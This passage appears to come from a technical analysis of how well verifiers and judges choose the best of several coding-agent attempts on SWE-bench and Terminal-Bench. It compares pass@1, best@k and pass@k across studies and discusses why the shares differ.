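Accepting every attempt scored above "low" gives t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, as before. But if the system submits the top-scoring attempt on a task with p = 0.3, best@k rises to 56% with six attempts, falls to 44% with 16, and eventually reaches 15%, half the success rate of a single attempt. It falls because, with enough attempts, at least one will almost certainly score in the highest band, where failures outnumber successes by about six to one.

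If the highest band instead held 25% of successes and 1% of failures, with t and f unchanged, the limit would be 91%. A graded score can therefore do much better or much worse than a simple verdict.

This can explain why extra attempts sometimes lower best@k, which the accept-or-reject formula cannot. Shum and colleagues give a similar explanation for the declines they saw with small training sets. A larger pool is more likely to contain an unfamiliar trajectory, and one wrongly high score is enough to cause a wrong selection.

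Iyengar found that choosing the top score on the R2E-Gym attempts beat every fixed threshold whenever there were at least two attempts. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, choosing the answer with the top combined score from many judges and reward models gave about 43%, while using a single judge's verdict gave 46% to 49%.

### The share captured in coding studies

The table gives the share of the gap captured in each study, ordered from the weakest policy to the strongest. All rows but the last use SWE-bench Verified, and the Nebius rows use only 50 of its tasks.

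| Verifier | Policy | Attempts | pass@1 | best@k | pass@k | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Gym | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fine-tuned | 16 | 20.6% | 32.0% | 42.8% | 51% |
| Nebius critic | GPT-4o | 5 | 22.0% | 34.0% | 46.0% | 50% |
| Agentic Rubrics | Qwen3-32B | 16 | 22.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% | 63% |
| Nebius critic | Qwen2.5-72B, fine-tuned | 5 | 22.8% | 32.3% | 41.8% | 50% |
| R2E-Gym, combined | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fine-tuned | 26 | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% | 55% |
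| Agentic Rubrics | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 16 | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% | 56% |
| DeepSWE, combined | Qwen3-32B, trained by reinforcement learning | 16 | 42.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% | 58% |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, rerun | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 72.6% | 74.3% | 80.6% | 21% |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, rerun | MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 | 75.5% | 75.9% | 82.2% | 6% |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier | Three models | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
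| LLM-as-a-Verifier | GPT-5.5 (Terminal-Bench) | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |

Verifiers captured at least half of a perfect selector's gain for every policy that solved fewer than 45% of tasks in one attempt, but less than 40% of that gain for every policy that solved more than 70% of tasks.

SWE-RM captured at least 21% of a perfect selector's gain for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and at least 23% for Qwen3-Coder-Max. Shum and colleagues do not report pass@32, so these minimums assume that a perfect selector would solve every task. If pass@32 were 85% for Qwen3-Coder-Max, the share would be 42%.

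By the same reasoning, Scout captured at least 46% of the gap on Terminal-Bench, higher than any strong policy's share in the table, though Scout may have been trained on the same tasks. If the SWE-bench candidates that Rahman and colleagues used are the three-model attempts in the table, Scout captured about 23% of the gap on SWE-bench.

Web agents are harder to include because Web-Shepherd and its successors choose among actions within a run, so there is no set of finished attempts for a perfect selector to pick from. The formula does give a rough estimate for an outcome judge. WebJudge-7B accepted 78% of successes and 8% of failures, which implies a limit of 87% on tasks with p = 0.4 and 34% on tasks with p = 0.05. These limits are probably too high, because rates measured across many tasks can overstate how well a judge separates attempts at the same task. For R2E-Gym's reading model,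 Iyengar found an AUC of 0.79 across all issues but 0.75 within individual issues.

### Why the rows are not directly comparable

The *number of attempts* changes the share even if the verifier stays the same. In the first example, with p = 0.3, the share falls from 70% with two attempts to 51% with 16, because pass@k keeps rising after best@k has levelled off. The strong policies in the table made only three or five attempts, which should raise their shares.

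*Mixed pools* raise pass@k, since one model may solve a task that another fails. Kwok and colleagues report that a perfect selector choosing from every trajectory on the public Terminal-Bench leaderboard would reach 98.9%. But mixing often helps less than it seems to, because models tend to fail on the same tasks. Iyengar calculated that combining two models on mathematics problems would gain 5 points if their failures were independent, but the real gain was 1.6.

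A mixed pool also complicates the baseline. LLM-as-a-Verifier captures 25% of a perfect selector's gain over a random choice among three models, but only 18% of the gain over always submitting the best model's attempt, which succeeds 76.8% of the time. Even with one model, the baseline can vary. R2E-Gym's baseline of 34.4% comes from a single attempt at temperature 0, while Iyengar found an average of 32.5% on nearly the same tasks. Using that average would raise R2E-Gym's share from 55% to 58%.

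The share a verifier captures is imprecise when a perfect selector's gain is small. On Terminal-Bench, that gain is eight tasks, and the verifier captured three of them. One more would have raised its share from 38% to 50%. In the MiniMax rerun by Zou and colleagues, ordinary variation between runs could shift the share by about 14 percentage points, so the 6% could easily have been 20%.

Measuring only tasks with mixed outcomes doesn't change a verifier's share, because no selector can gain anything on the others. The OpenHands critic's share is 38% both on the 148 such tasks and on all 500. A random subset, like Nebius's 50 tasks, adds uncertainty, because one solved task more or less would change the Qwen policy's share by about 11 percentage points.

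Finally, *flawed tests* affect pass@k itself, since the "perfect" selector picks whichever patch passes the hidden tests. These flaws probably account for more of the gap for strong agents, since Aggarwal and Hu flagged the tests as too strict in about two thirds of the tasks that leading agents fail.

### Do harder tasks explain the smaller shares?

A stronger agent solves the easier tasks every time, so the tasks where selection matters may be harder. In the formula, a low p does reduce the share, but the effect depends on the number of attempts:

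| Attempts | p = 0.05 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 63% | 65% | 72% |
| 16 | 27% | 51% | 74% |

With two attempts, the share is t − f, whatever p is. The verifier makes a difference only when one attempt succeeds and the other fails, and it then picks the successful one with probability (1 + t − f)/2, compared with 1/2 for a random choice. With three attempts, p still has only a small effect, so a low chance of success cannot explain shares of 6% to 25%. The verifiers must have been worse at separating correct attempts from wrong ones, with a t − f closer to 0.25 than to 0.7.

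The tasks may be harder to judge rather than harder to solve. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found that judges accepted more failed patches from stronger agents, even on the same issues. The judge's strength relative to the policy could also matter. Agentic Rubrics used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to judge much weaker Qwen models, while Kwok and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge GPT-5.5. In the rerun, each policy judged its own attempts.

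Comparisons within a study remove some of these differences and show a much weaker trend. Agentic Rubrics' share of a perfect selector's gain fell only from 63% to 56% with the stronger policy. SWE-RM gained 11.6, 10.4 and 7.6 points for its three policies, ordered from weakest to strongest. Those gains equal 18%, 21% and 23% of the tasks that a single attempt failed. This proportion rises slightly with the policy's strength, but SWE-RM was trained on attempts by the two stronger policies and not by the weakest.
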